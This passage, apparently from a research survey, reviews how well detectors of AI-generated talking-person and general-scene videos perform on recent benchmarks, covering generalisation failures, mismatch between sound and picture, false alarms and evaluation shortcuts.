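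The failures that Guan and colleagues found in commercial generators are examples of an imperfect link between sound and picture. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026) identifies a deeper cause, which is that a generator ties the sound to an incidental feature of the picture instead of to whatever produces the sound. The paper proves that the usual remedy, aligning both tracks to one shared internal representation, does not remove this fault, and confirms the result in controlled experiments. The experiments used synthesised sound and a deliberately constructed false link, because the fault can be measured only when the false link is known. They therefore don't show how often commercial generators have the fault.

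If a generator reproduced the real link between sound and picture exactly, the dependence term would be zero, but the audio and video terms would remain. According to *Deepfakes in the Foundation-Model Era*, all the outputs of a family of diffusion models pass through the same decoder, whose reconstruction errors leave a trace that belongs to the video term. A swapped face can leave a seam where it meets the genuine frame, but the survey points out that detectors lose this cue in fully generated video, where every pixel is new.

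Peng and colleagues built DAV-Det on these two terms alone. It estimates the probabilities that the sound is fake and that the picture is fake, and takes the larger of the two. This suits a clip with only one false track. For jointly generated video, where both tracks are false, taking the larger value discards some evidence. If, starting from even odds, each track separately gives a 60% probability of forgery, the larger value is 60%. Adding the logarithms, as the formula does when the dependence term is zero, multiplies the two tracks' odds of 1.5 to 1, giving 2.25 to 1, or 69%.

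Both terms require some knowledge of $q$, which a detector usually gets from examples of fakes, so unseen generators remain a problem. The dependence term can be nonzero even if one coherence score is no lower for fakes than for real clips. SyncNet and AVH-Align take their wrong pairs from within a single clip, so their scores contain almost no information about whether the voice belongs to the face. A generator could match real speech on lip timing and still give a person the wrong voice.

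## Test results on jointly generated talking people

In March 2026, Peng and colleagues released HiFi-AVDF, a set of talking-person clips from six commercial generators, and tested several mismatch detectors on it. Detectors that had AUCs of 87% to 99% on an older set had AUCs of 58% to 76% on this one. Joint generation may have caused the drop, but the new fakes also differ from the old ones in the picture, and detectors that ignore the sound did about as badly.

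### The HiFi-AVDF test

Peng and colleagues chose about 2,000 real clips by hand from AVSpeech, a collection of YouTube footage, leaving out any that were very short, noisy or poor in quality. From each clip they saved one frame, the soundtrack and a description written by Google's Gemini model. One of the six generators then used some of this material to make a fake counterpart, and human experts screened the results for quality. The finished set pairs 1,905 fakes with 1,905 real clips, all 4 to 10 seconds long at 25 frames a second.

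AVAD and AVH-Align were trained only on genuine video. The other detectors were trained on FakeAVCeleb, whose fakes come from face-swap, lip-sync and voice-cloning programs. The table compares the detectors' AUCs on HiFi-AVDF with those on KoDF, the older Korean-language dataset.

| Detector | What it examines | KoDF | HiFi-AVDF | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVAD | Fit between lips and sound | 86.9% | 61.7% | −25.2 |
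| AVH-Align | Fit between lips and sound | 90.1% | 58.3% | −31.8 |
| AVFF | Both tracks | 95.5% | 65.3% | −30.2 |
| PIA | Language, face movement and identity | 95.0% | 66.4% | −28.6 |
| HAVIC | Both tracks and the fit between them | 98.9% | 75.8% | −23.1 |
| LipFD | Both tracks | – | 62.3% | – |
| RealForensics | Picture only | 93.6% | 61.9% | −31.7 |
| Effort | Picture only | – | 64.2% | – |

HAVIC, Peng and colleagues' own detector, had an AUC nine points higher than that of PIA, the next best. Chance variation in training explains little of this lead, since five training runs gave AUCs between 74.9% and 76.5%. Even so, HAVIC rated a random fake as less suspicious than a random real clip about a quarter of the time.

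### How HAVIC works

HAVIC looks for flaws in the sound, flaws in the picture, and mismatches between them. Like AVFF, it is trained first on genuine video and then on labelled fakes. The genuine video comes from LRS2, a set of about 97,000 clips from British television. HAVIC processes 3.2 seconds at a time, as 16 images of the face and a spectrogram, a grid showing the sound's strength at each frequency and moment.

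In this first stage, HAVIC has to reconstruct the 90% of the picture and about 81% of the sound that are hidden from it, which teaches it what faces and voices normally look and sound like. It also has to predict a summary of the whole soundtrack from the picture, and a summary of the picture from the soundtrack, which teaches it how the two fit together overall.

A separate task teaches fine timing. HAVIC divides each clip into eight segments of 0.4 seconds and learns to give the sound and picture of the same segment similar embeddings, and all other combinations dissimilar ones. For picture segment $t$ of clip $i$, the training error is

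$$\ell=-\log\frac{\exp(s^{i,i}_{t,t}/\tau)}{\sum_j\sum_{t'}w^{i,j}_{t,t'}\exp(s^{i,j}_{t,t'}/\tau)}$$

Here $s^{i,j}_{t,t'}$ is the cosine similarity between that picture segment and sound segment $t'$ of clip $j$, and $\tau$ is a constant, 0.07. The weight $w$ is 1 for the correct pair and for sound from another clip. For the other segments of the same clip it is

$$w=1-2\sigma(-|t-t'|)$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A neighbouring segment therefore counts 0.46, one two steps away counts 0.76, and one three steps away counts 0.91. Neighbouring moments of speech often sound alike, so full weight would punish HAVIC for similarities that really exist. Suppose the correct sound has a similarity of 0.5, a neighbouring segment 0.4 and a segment from another clip 0.1. With full weight on the neighbour the error is 0.22, and with the reduced weight it is 0.11.

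Unlike SyncNet and AVH-Align, HAVIC also takes wrong pairs from other clips, so it can learn whether a voice suits a face.

In the second stage, Peng and colleagues discarded the reconstruction parts and trained a classifier on FakeAVCeleb. The classifier receives features from four depths of the sound and picture networks, plus features that combine the two tracks, and learns how much weight to give each. During training, two extra classifiers, one for each track, help keep HAVIC from relying only on the easier track.

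For a longer clip, HAVIC moves its 3.2-second window forward in steps of 0.4 seconds and averages the results. Like AVFF, it uses only five images a second, so it can miss a brief closing of the lips.

### What else changed between the two sets

KoDF is an easier test than it seems for a detector trained on FakeAVCeleb, because three of the six programs that Peng and colleagues list for KoDF (FaceSwap, FSGAN and Wav2Lip) also made fakes for FakeAVCeleb. Such a detector was not trained on fakes from any of the six programs behind HiFi-AVDF. RealForensics examines only the picture, so a closer match between sound and picture can't have caused its 31.7-point drop from KoDF to HiFi-AVDF, which was larger than the drops for AVAD, AVFF, PIA and HAVIC. Effort, which also ignores the sound, scored 64.2%, almost the same as AVFF, which uses both sound and picture.

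Neither AVAD nor AVH-Align had trained on any fakes, so unfamiliar generation programs don't explain their losses. Either sound and picture match better in the new fakes than in KoDF's, or they match worse in the new real clips. Peng and colleagues favour the first explanation, calling the fakes "tightly synchronized". The real clips probably contribute too, since internet video often has a constant delay between sound and picture, and AVH-Align judges each frame without correcting for it. AVAD tolerates a constant delay but still lost 25 points, so better-matched fakes are the likelier main cause.

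The fakes also don't all come from joint generation. Peng and colleagues gave Seedance 1.0 a frame and the real clip's own soundtrack, and the generator animated the face to match. This produced lip-synced videos with a genuine voice, like Wav2Lip's fakes with real sound. Sora 2 received only a written description because it didn't accept a reference face, while the other four generators received a description and a frame. Only Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 clearly generate sound and picture together. For WAN 2.5, Kling 2.5 and PixVerse V5, Peng and colleagues describe the input but not whether the sound was generated with the picture or in a later step.

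| Detector | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 | WAN 2.5 | Kling 2.5 | PixVerse V5 | Seedance 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the sound arose | Joint | Joint | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Given in advance |
| AVAD | 67.1% | 61.9% | 61.1% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 59.3% |
| AVH-Align | 56.8% | 59.2% | 57.4% | 55.7% | 75.8% | 49.0% |
| AVFF | 60.6% | 50.2% | 74.4% | 78.3% | 53.9% | 74.4% |
| PIA | 65.1% | 72.9% | 65.2% | 73.1% | 57.2% | 65.0% |
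| HAVIC | 65.9% | 70.5% | 78.0% | 84.7% | 74.4% | 81.1% |
| LipFD | 59.5% | 56.1% | 61.9% | 68.5% | 60.2% | 67.6% |
| RealForensics | 58.2% | 59.3% | 64.9% | 62.9% | 60.5% | 65.7% |
| Effort | 62.0% | 67.3% | 66.9% | 70.6% | 59.3% | 59.0% |

If each generator supplied a sixth of the fakes, sampling alone would give each of these figures a margin of about four points either way. Small differences between columns therefore mean little. (The six figures for AVH-Align also average 59.0%, slightly above the published 58.3%.)

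On the two clearly joint generators, AVAD averaged 64.5% and AVH-Align 58.0%. Both are above 50%, so the sound and picture of these fakes still fit together a little less well, or less naturally, than in the real clips. AVH-Align showed no sign of the reversal it had on TalkingHeadBench. Seedance's lip-synced clips were harder for both detectors, and AVH-Align was at chance on them. In this set, the mismatch was at least as hard to detect when a good program worked from a finished voice track as when sound and picture were generated jointly.

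HAVIC and AVFF did worse on Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 than on Seedance. HAVIC averaged 68.2% on the first two and reached 81.1% on Seedance, while AVFF averaged 55.4% and reached 74.4%. This may be because they were trained on FakeAVCeleb, which contains thousands of clips in which a program fitted a face to real sound, but none with jointly generated tracks. The gap is the best hint in the table that joint generation makes detection harder, but it is based on only two generators, and PixVerse V5 was almost as hard for AVFF as Sora 2.

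AVH-Align did better than HAVIC on PixVerse V5, which is unusual. AVAD reached only 59.1%, which is evidence against the soundtrack having been added after the picture was finished. Adding it later would produce AVH-Align's result, but AVAD should then have done well too.

### How much the fit between tracks still helped

Peng and colleagues also tested versions of HAVIC with parts removed. The table gives their AUCs.

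| Version of HAVIC | KoDF | HiFi-AVDF |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98.9% | 75.8% |
| Without the segment-by-segment alignment task | 94.4% | 64.2% |
| With alignment of whole clips instead of segments | 96.8% | 70.8% |
| Without predicting one track from the other | 97.2% | 72.3% |
| Without reconstructing hidden parts | 90.2% | 65.6% |
| Without any training on genuine video first | 71.0% | 57.6% |
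| Picture classifier alone, no sound | 93.7% | 61.4% |

Leaving out the alignment task lowered HAVIC's score on HiFi-AVDF by 11.6 points, to Effort's level. Aligning whole clips recovered some of the loss, and aligning segments recovered the rest. Comparing sound and picture over spans of less than half a second therefore seems to have helped HAVIC detect these fakes.

But the alignment task could have helped in another way. It teaches HAVIC's networks how speech and faces go together, which can improve a detector even when it doesn't compare the tracks, as BRAVEn's lip embeddings did. HAVIC's AUC also depended on the weight given to alignment. It was 67.1% with a tenth of the chosen weight and 69.8% with a hundred times the chosen weight. Peng and colleagues compared seven weights on the same three test sets they used to report results, so the final figure may be slightly too high.

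Removing the sound lowered the score by 14.4 points, but that drop combines the loss of the comparison between sound and picture with the loss of any evidence in the sound itself. HAVIC was trained on FakeAVCeleb, whose cloned voices begin with a short silence that Peng and colleagues don't mention trimming, so it might flag a generated clip just because the clip opens with a pause. Seedance's clips mostly avoid this problem because their voices are genuine, and HAVIC did well on them. But the published results don't break down the picture-only score by generator, so that success could come from just the face as easily as from the match between face and voice. An AUC for HAVIC's sound classifier alone would help separate these explanations, but Peng and colleagues report one only for the picture classifier.

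### Picture-only detectors on newer generators

Results on three sets of generated talking people from 2026 suggest that detectors that ignore sound don't cope well with new generators unless they have trained on similar fakes. Better-matched sound is therefore probably not the main problem for detectors.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) started with 271 real five-second clips of one person talking to a camera, making an official statement or giving an interview. Gemini described four frames from each clip, and seven generators worked from the descriptions, producing 2,420 fakes. The open models also made versions from the clip's first frame. The commercial generators were Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0, Wan 2.6 and Grok Imagine 1.0, and the open ones were Wan 2.2, HunyuanVideo 1.5 and LTX 2.3. Several of these generators can produce sound with the picture, but the researchers left sound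 out of the dataset, so none of the nine detectors tested used it.

All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++. The best, GenD-PE, had an AUC of 69.7% on all the clips together and 72.7% when averaged over generators. Its AUC was 89.9% on Celeb-DF++, a set of face swaps and animated faces. DFD-FCG's AUC fell from 94.3% to 49.8%.

The two detectors that analyse movement over time did worse on clips from commercial generators than on those from open ones. DFD-FCG had an AUC of 34.5% on commercial clips and 57.4% on open ones, and PwTF-DVD had 48.3% and 70.5%. Effort had an AUC of 13.6% on Grok Imagine, so mismatch detectors are not the only ones that can score below 50%.

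Mouth movement may help explain DFD-FCG's results. Cascone and colleagues found that exaggerating it made this detector miss far more fakes, and one of Shykula and colleagues' published prompts describes a mouth "moving dynamically". Shykula and colleagues didn't test whether the mouths in their fakes moved more than those in the real videos.

Retraining helped, but unevenly. Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on official-statement clips, using fakes from one open generator at a time, and tested it on the other two kinds of scene. Training on HunyuanVideo 1.5 fakes raised its AUC from 66.5% to 96.8% on Grok Imagine and from 76.6% to 95.6% on Veo 3.1, but lowered it from 71.0% to 69.9% on Kling 3.0. The average over all generators rose from 76.0% to 82.3%. Training on Wan 2.2 fakes barely changed the average, and training on LTX 2.3 fakes lowered it to 72.3%. Some visible traces evidently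 carry over from one new generator to another, but a developer can't easily tell in advance which generator's fakes will contain them.

### What people notice without sound

Shykula and colleagues also asked volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, to judge muted five-second clips. Each session had 30 clips, half of them fake, drawn equally from DF26, Celeb-DF++ and DeepSpeak v2, a set of face swaps, lip-synced videos and animated faces. They collected 232 sessions from an estimated 118 people.

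| Set | Real clips judged real | Fakes judged fake |
|---|---|---|
| DF26 | 76.0% | 52.6% |
| Celeb-DF++ | 75.5% | 74.5% |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 72.8% | 69.8% |

Volunteers called 52.6% of DF26's fake clips fake, but only 24.0% of its real ones. With equal numbers of each, that is about 64% correct. Shykula and colleagues describe the 52.6% as barely above chance, which understates how well people did, because someone guessing blindly would call both kinds fake equally often.

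People caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine, 75.2% from Wan 2.6, 58.5% from Kling 3.0 and 47.5% from Veo 3.1. When LTX 2.3 started from the first frame of a real clip, they caught only 25.2%, about the rate at which they wrongly flagged real footage, so they could not tell these clips from real ones. Three of the detectors still had AUCs between 79.5% and 83.8% on these clips, apparently because they found traces that viewers can't see.

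Muting the clips kept the evidence equal across the three sets, but it also removed any mismatch between voice and lips, so the study can't show how often people would have noticed one.

### Training on the new fakes

Leotta and colleagues tested 15 picture-based detectors on SynthForensics, a set of 20,445 clips from eight open generators. They modelled the clips on real ones from FaceForensics++ and a similar collection, DFD. Two of the generators, LTX-2.3 and daVinci-MagiHuman, make sound and picture jointly. The 12 detectors designed for faces lost 13 to 55 AUC points, 27 on average, compared with their scores on FaceForensics++. The best of them, DFD-FCG, reached an AUC of 86.6%. Three detectors designed for fully generated video did worse than most of the face detectors, with AUCs of 48.9%, 49.2% and 59.0%. Heavy compression lowered the average AUC of all 15 from 68% to 45%.

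DFD-FCG scores 86.6% here but 49.8% on DF26, a gap that is hard to explain by differences between the generators alone. DFD-FCG trained on FaceForensics++, which supplied the real clips in this part of SynthForensics but not those in DF26. When Leotta and colleagues used celebrity footage as the real clips instead, DFD-FCG's AUC dropped to 77.1%. Its higher score may therefore come partly from familiarity with the real footage.

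Detectors can learn to recognise jointly generated talking people. Leotta and colleagues trained nine detectors from scratch on clips from four generators, including LTX-2.3, and tested them on four others, including daVinci-MagiHuman. Seven of the nine had AUCs between 87.6% and 98.8% on the unseen generators, close to their scores on the four they were trained on. The real clips came from FaceForensics++ in both training and testing, which made the task easier than if the real footage had also been unfamiliar.

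The detectors did worse on older fakes, and eight of the nine had average AUCs between 50% and 65% on face swaps and similar forgeries. Fine-tuning existing detectors instead raised most of them to between 96% and 99% on SynthForensics but lowered their scores on older fakes. FTCN, for example, fell from 99.7% to 57.1% on FaceForensics++.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HumanForge*, found much weaker transfer between sources. Their 18,849 fakes show people talking, moving and handling objects, and come from 16 generating and editing set-ups, including Veo and Kling. They trained seven picture-based detectors on one source at a time. OmniAID was the most accurate, both on the source it was trained on (99.8%) and on the other 15 (62.8% on average). The accuracy of another detector, Effort, fell from 99.7% to 60.7%.

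The variety of the training data may explain much of the difference. Leotta and colleagues trained on four generators at once, each generating video from text and from an image, while Xu and colleagues trained on only one source. The measures differ too. Accuracy depends on a threshold, so a detector whose scores all shift on a new generator can look much worse by accuracy than by AUC.

Results also depended on the training source. OmniAID averaged 78.9% on the other sources after training on LTX's text-guided clips, but only 50.6% after training on AnchorCrafter, a program that shows presenters handling products. Here too, compression lowered OmniAID's accuracy on the sources it was trained on, from 99.8% to 75.6% at the heaviest setting.

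HumanForge has 2,721 speech clips, but the programs that made them fitted the face to a voice track, as Seedance did in HiFi-AVDF. The seven detectors didn't use the soundtrack, so these clips didn't test whether they could detect mismatches either.

### Mismatch detection on generators from late 2026

HiFi-AVDF's six generators all date from 2025, and none of these studies ran a mismatch detector on talking people from Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0 or Gemini Omni. The newer tests that use sound test other kinds of clips. In November 2026, Raza and colleagues retrained four detectors, including HAVIC, on MOZAIC, but none of the clips in that set were jointly generated. *PIVOT* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested FGI, a detector for mismatches in videos of people, on clips from Seedance 2.0 and Veo 3.1 Fast. FGI was 49.5% and 45.9% accurate, respectively, but the clips show physical events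 such as bouncing balls. In MVAD's general scenes, Peng and colleagues found that sound and picture match better in fakes than in real clips.

The way researchers choose fakes also affects how much mismatch a test contains. Raza and colleagues used SyncNet to screen their generated clips for lip-sync, and dropped 21.0% of the candidates from Wan2.2-S2V, a program that animates a face from a voice track, for failing this or another quality check. Peng and colleagues had human experts screen HiFi-AVDF. A careful forger would also discard bad clips, so the screening is realistic for deliberate fraud, but it probably makes the fakes in these sets harder to detect than ordinary generated video.

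Evidence also suggests that common lip-sync scores miss errors that people notice. *PVSync* (2026) introduces a scorer that judges individual phonemes and compares it with older scorers on clips from talking-head generators. After any constant delay was corrected, 96 people judged whether the mouth matched the speech in 400 moments of 0.48 seconds each. The AUC here measures how reliably a scorer ranked a moment that most viewers rejected as worse than one that most accepted.

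| Scorer | AUC against viewers' judgment | Bad moments found |
|---|---|---|
| SyncNet, distance | 66.4% | 28% |
| SyncNet, confidence | 70.5% | 38% |
| StableSyncNet | 79.4% | 56% |
| *PVSync*, whole moment | 78.8% | 56% |
| *PVSync*, worst phoneme | 83.6% | 70% |
| One human viewer | – | 59% |

The last column uses thresholds at which each scorer wrongly flagged 16% of the acceptable moments. SyncNet's confidence score (LSE-C), which developers of joint generators often report, found little more than a third of the moments that looked wrong to viewers. Another scorer found 70% of them when it rated each moment by its worst phoneme, compared with 56% when it rated the moment as a whole.

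AVAD's synchronisation network is similar to SyncNet, so AVAD's AUC of 61.7% on HiFi-AVDF may understate how much mismatch the clips still contain.

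## Test results on scenes without a talking person

Many genuine videos show nobody speaking and have sound from outside the picture, such as music added to holiday footage, narration over pictures of a storm, or a dog barking behind the camera. Dubbed films also combine pictures with sound from elsewhere. A detector that relies on sound and picture matching can mistake all of these for forgeries.

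### How often real sound comes from elsewhere

*AVID* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a test of whether AI models notice conflicts between sound and picture. Its clips come from YouTube videos that an earlier project had selected because the sound matched the picture. Software was used to find speech and visible faces in the clips. In 41.8% of them someone spoke with a face in view, in 23.0% someone spoke with no speaker in view, and 35.2% had no speech. More than a third of the clips with speech therefore had no visible speaker, and the share could well be higher in videos not selected for matching sound.

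Added music is another common case. *HarmonySet* (2025), a dataset for studying how music suits video, consists entirely of YouTube Shorts whose uploaders added background music. The music may suit the clip's mood, but nothing in the picture produces it.

### The MVAD test set

*MVAD* (Hu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of more than 200,000 clips of people, animals, objects and scenery, in realistic and anime styles. The dataset uses the same four labels as FakeAVCeleb.

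| Label | Clips | Where the sound and picture came from |
|---|---|---|
| Real video, real audio | 111,000 | 80,000 clips of talking people, 30,000 Shorts from *HarmonySet*, 1,000 other videos |
| Real video, fake audio | 31,880 | Real footage with a soundtrack generated to fit it |
| Fake video, fake audio | 62,178 | 59,892 silent generated videos with a soundtrack generated afterwards, 2,286 clips with both tracks from one process |
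| Fake video, real audio | 10,700 | A still image animated to fit a real soundtrack |

Only about 2% of the fakes are jointly generated, and these come from Sora 2, Veo 3 and three versions of Kling. In nearly all the others, a program generated sound to fit a finished video or video to fit finished sound. Four programs produced all the added soundtracks, and each added sound to every silent video.

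Hu and colleagues also screened real and fake clips differently. A language model rated each fake for picture quality, sound quality and synchronisation, and human experts judged only the fakes that scored at least 7 out of 10 on all three. The real clips had to pass checks on subject, technical properties and clarity, but not on synchronisation. This removes badly matched fakes but keeps badly matched real clips.

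### A similarity score that ranks clips backwards

In July 2026, Peng and colleagues used PE-AV, a network trained to recognise which sounds and pictures go together, to measure the fit between sound and picture in FakeAVCeleb and MVAD. The AUC was 82.48% on FakeAVCeleb but 40.28% on MVAD, so in MVAD a random fake had a better fit than a random real clip about 60% of the time.

The way MVAD was made is a likely explanation. A program that generates a soundtrack for a silent video of a dog will probably produce barking and little else, while a real recording may contain traffic, a conversation off camera or a pop song. Hu and colleagues' screening would widen this difference. PE-AV's similarity score also reflects whether the sound suits the scene as a whole, so a fake can score well even if its sounds are slightly mistimed.

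Peng and colleagues don't specify which MVAD clips they measured. In Hu and colleagues' original division of the set, nearly all the real test clips are Shorts with added music, but all the real training clips show people talking. Peng and colleagues had no labels for the test clips of a competition based on MVAD, so they may have measured training clips. In that case, added music would not explain the low similarity of the real clips.

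The set contains so few jointly generated clips that the result applies mainly to soundtracks added afterwards. Hu and colleagues give more direct evidence on current generators in a later version of their paper. They trained six detectors on clips from Sora 2 and tested them on clips from three newer generators. The table shows the detectors' accuracy.

| Detector | What it examines | Kling 3.0 | Vidu Q2 | Seedance 2.0 |
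|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-CLIP | Picture only | 59.2% | 52.8% | 54.9% |
| D3 | Picture only | 64.0% | 51.9% | 56.5% |
| DeMamba | Picture only | 51.3% | 50.3% | 55.1% |
| LipFD | Both tracks | 64.8% | 68.7% | 63.8% |
| AVFF | Both tracks | 43.7% | 54.9% | 34.6% |
| AVH-Align | Fit between lips and sound | 36.1% | 32.8% | 23.1% |

AVH-Align did much worse than guessing. It flagged 84% of the Kling fakes, 68% of the Vidu fakes and 44% of the Seedance fakes, and the other published scores imply that it also flagged nearly all the real clips. A scene with no speaking face gives AVH-Align no lip movement to compare with the sound, so its poor results may have little to do with how well the generators link sound and picture.

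Hu and colleagues also trained the three detectors that use sound on two types of fake and tested them on the third, for example training on clips with a fake picture and testing on real footage with fake sound. No detector averaged more than 63% accuracy. They also tested detectors on damaged clips. Random noise reduced the share of fully fake clips that AVFF caught from 48% to 1%.

### Judging the tracks separately

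Peng and colleagues concluded that a detector for general scenes should not depend on whether sound and picture match, so DAV-Det scores the two separately and takes the higher score. Four of DAV-Det's six developers had also worked on HAVIC, which they presented in March 2026 as evidence for checking coherence between sound and picture. HAVIC was designed for talking people, so the two positions are compatible.

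DAV-Det's picture detector scores 16 frames from a clip and averages the scores. It analyzes each frame as a whole, in small patches, and in larger regions formed by grouping similar patches. The sound detector splits the soundtrack into three-second windows, checks each for unnatural patterns over time and across frequencies, and averages the results. Because the picture detector scores each frame separately, it can miss an object that moves unnaturally but looks normal in every frame.

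To decide which track is fake, DAV-Det multiplies the two detectors' probabilities. If it gives the picture a 90% chance of being fake and the sound a 30% chance, the four labels get these probabilities:

| | Real audio | Fake audio |
|---|---|---|
| **Real video** | 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% | 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% |
| **Fake video** | 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% | 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% |

DAV-Det would label this clip "fake video, real audio". If the sound was also generated, the label is wrong about the audio but still correct that the clip is fake.

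In 2026 DAV-Det won a competition on general scenes run by the AI Safety Workshop at IJCAI, a large AI conference. The data came from MVAD, and entrants could not use outside data. DAV-Det had an AUC of 96.17% and an accuracy of 91.9% at separating real clips from fakes. Its F1 was 0.687 at choosing among the four labels. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of clips with a given label that a detector finds with the share of clips it gives that label that are correct. DAV-Det won narrowly, with a final score of 0.8460, compared with 0.8438 for the runner-up and 0.8349 for the fifth-placed team.

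### What the competition leaves open

The AUC of 96.17% may or may not include results on generators that were absent from DAV-Det's training data. In MVAD's original division, none of the video generators in the test part appear in the training part, but neither the organisers nor Peng and colleagues confirm that the competition kept this division. Peng and colleagues also tested DAV-Det's picture detector, which had an AUC of 99.7%, and its sound detector, which had 99.4%, on a random tenth of a sample of the training clips, which would come from familiar generators. The lower official result suggests that the competition's test clips were less familiar, but there are no scores for individual generators to show whether Sora 2 or Veo 3 was harder to detect than the rest.

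The sound is a weaker test of unfamiliar fakes because the four programs that made the added soundtracks appear in both parts of MVAD, so the sound detector could have learned the traces these programs leave.

Another possible problem is that detectors could learn shortcuts. The real test clips in MVAD last 10 to 60 seconds, while most of the fakes last 10 seconds or less. Most of the real test clips also have music that an uploader added. A detector could learn to treat ordinary recorded music as a sign that a clip is real, and a forger could then fool it by adding a song. Peng and colleagues report no test for this.

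### Language models as inconsistency detectors

General-purpose language models that accept sound and video might notice that a soundtrack is wrong for a scene without being trained on fakes. In *AVFakeBench*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 11 of these models on 3,000 clips, half of people speaking and half of other scenes such as animals, traffic and sport. For the fakes in the second half, they generated or edited the picture first and then made the sound with another program, so these clips are not jointly generated either.

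None of the models beat the 66.7% accuracy of always answering "fake", since two-thirds of the clips were fake. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 60.1% accurate and GPT-4o 57.1%. Gemini did worse on general scenes (54.5%) than on people speaking (63.7%). When the models also had to identify the type of forgery, Gemini was right about only 6.8% of the clips with local edits.

Xia and colleagues also tested two specialised detectors, which did even worse on general scenes. LipFD was 45.6% accurate on people speaking and 21.2% on other scenes, and AVH-Align was 51.8% and 28.6% accurate. A detector that always answered "real" would have been 33.3% accurate.

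Newer models do better when the conflict is obvious. For AVID, Chen and colleagues altered the sound of real videos in eight ways. They gave a man in an interview a woman's voice, for example, and replaced the commentary on a triathlon with a cooking lesson. Human reviewers removed cases where the conflict was hard to notice. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 69.7% accurate on short clips, half of which contained a conflict, and 84.9% accurate on full videos, which averaged about four minutes. Three-quarters of the full videos contained a conflict, so always answering "yes" would have been 75% accurate.

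Gemini 3.1 Pro was much worse at finding when the conflict occurred. Its time ranges overlapped the correct ones by 26.2% on average, measured as the shared time divided by the total time the two ranges cover. Chen and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-Omni, on their clips, which raised its overlap from 9.1% to 36.1% and its accuracy on short clips from 52.6% to 61.3%.

A forgery detector would face harder conditions than these. The unaltered AVID videos come from a collection selected for matching sound, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would wrongly flag an ordinary video with added music. A generated clip may also have no conflict between sound and picture, so a model that is good at finding conflicts could still miss it. On Raza and colleagues' clips of talking people, where the fakes mostly match in timing, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct label out of four only 35.6%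 of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Singing

Even when a person's mouth is visible, the link between lips and sound can differ from that of ordinary speech, as in singing. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Talking to Singing*, collected 2,600 real singing clips from YouTube and made 3,000 fakes with three programs that animate a face to fit a song. They tested detectors on these clips and on three sets of videos of people talking. The table gives the AUCs.

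| Detector | AVLips (talking) | FakeAVCeleb (talking) | TalkingHeadBench (talking) | Singing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipFD | 84.7% | 77.0% | 49.2% | 50.5% |
| AVAD | 73.2% | 84.8% | 48.1% | 48.3% |
| AVH-Align | 84.5% | 93.0% | 82.3% | 37.4% |
| T-AVFD, their own detector | 87.7% | 95.6% | 93.0% | 80.2% |

To check whether singing itself caused the drop, Liu and colleagues used one program, MEMO, to make 500 talking and 500 singing clips of the same people. AVH-Align's AUC was 88.0% on the talking clips and 42.4% on the singing ones. Accompaniment and long notes probably make it harder to measure how well lips match sound. Some real singers also mime to a studio recording, which would weaken that match in genuine clips, but Liu and colleagues didn't test for this.

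Liu and colleagues retrained AVH-Align on 1,500 real singing clips, which raised its AUC on singing from 37.4% to 63.5% but lowered its AUC on the speech clips in AVLips from 84.5% to 52.6%. T-AVFD avoids much of this problem by also comparing the face with written descriptions such as "a real human face" and "a fake human face". Its advantage on singing comes from the picture, since without these face features its AUC dropped to 45.1% on singing but was still 90.9% on TalkingHeadBench.

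Liu and colleagues' 82.3% for AVH-Align on TalkingHeadBench conflicts with Wei's 28.5%. Liu and colleagues retrained the detector on their own talking clips, and the two groups may also have prepared the test videos differently. The apparent reversal is therefore less certain than it would seem from Wei's figure alone.

### Checking the physics of an event

A detector can check whether the events in a scene are physically possible, instead of measuring how well the sound suits the scene. PIVOT, a detector by Zheng and colleagues, uses language models to describe the clip and other software to measure how objects move and when sounds occur. A language model then picks physical laws that apply to the scene, and PIVOT checks the measurements against them.

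In one generated clip of a bouncing ball, the height of successive bounces rose from 0.64 to 0.75 metres, although a ball loses energy with each bounce. The time between impact sounds also grew from 533 to 631 milliseconds, when it should have shrunk. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified the clip as real because the ball's path looked plausible and the sounds seemed to match it.

PIVOT was 70.3% accurate on a mix of real clips and Seedance 2.0 fakes, and 72.2% accurate when the fakes came from Veo 3.1 Fast. Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked directly whether the clips were real, was 54.0% accurate on the Seedance set and 57.2% on the Veo set. PIVOT's lead is smaller by F1, at 0.64 against 0.60 for Seedance and 0.66 against 0.63 for Veo. Zheng and colleagues chose clips of events with measurable motion, so the method would have much less motion to use in a shot of a quiet street.

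### False alarms on ordinary edited video

A mismatch rule would be most damaging on a platform that checks everything its users upload. In the earlier example, where one clip in a thousand was fake and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of real clips, only 8.3% of the flagged clips were fake. Suppose that a fifth of the real clips have a voice-over, dubbing or added music, and that the detector flags 90% of those and still flags 1% of the rest. The false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 18.8%. Out of 100,000 clips, the detector would flag the same 90 fakes and about 18,800 real clips, so fewer than one flagged clip in 200 would be fake.

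One fix is to apply the rule only when a speaker is visible, which a program could decide much as Chen and colleagues did, by detecting speech and faces. That would exclude most narration and music without speech, but not dubbed films, where the actors are visible while another person speaks their lines, or interviews that cut to the listener's face during an answer. Raising the threshold until dubbed films pass would also let through many cloned voices laid over real footage, because in both cases the speech doesn't match the lips.

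The fix also lets forgers easily avoid the check by keeping the speaker off screen. The rule would never apply to a generated news report that shows a burning building while an unseen reporter describes it, because there are no lips to check.

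## Finer comparisons of speech, face and identity

Even when a speaker's lips are in sync with the voice, a detector can look for smaller mismatches. For example, it can compare the mouth with the movements of the head, or the whole performance with genuine recordings of the person on screen. Researchers have tested most of these checks only on footage that a program edited or animated to fit a finished voice track. The exception is comparison with genuine recordings, which has had a small test on clips from Sora 2.

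### Comparing sound and mouth at every moment

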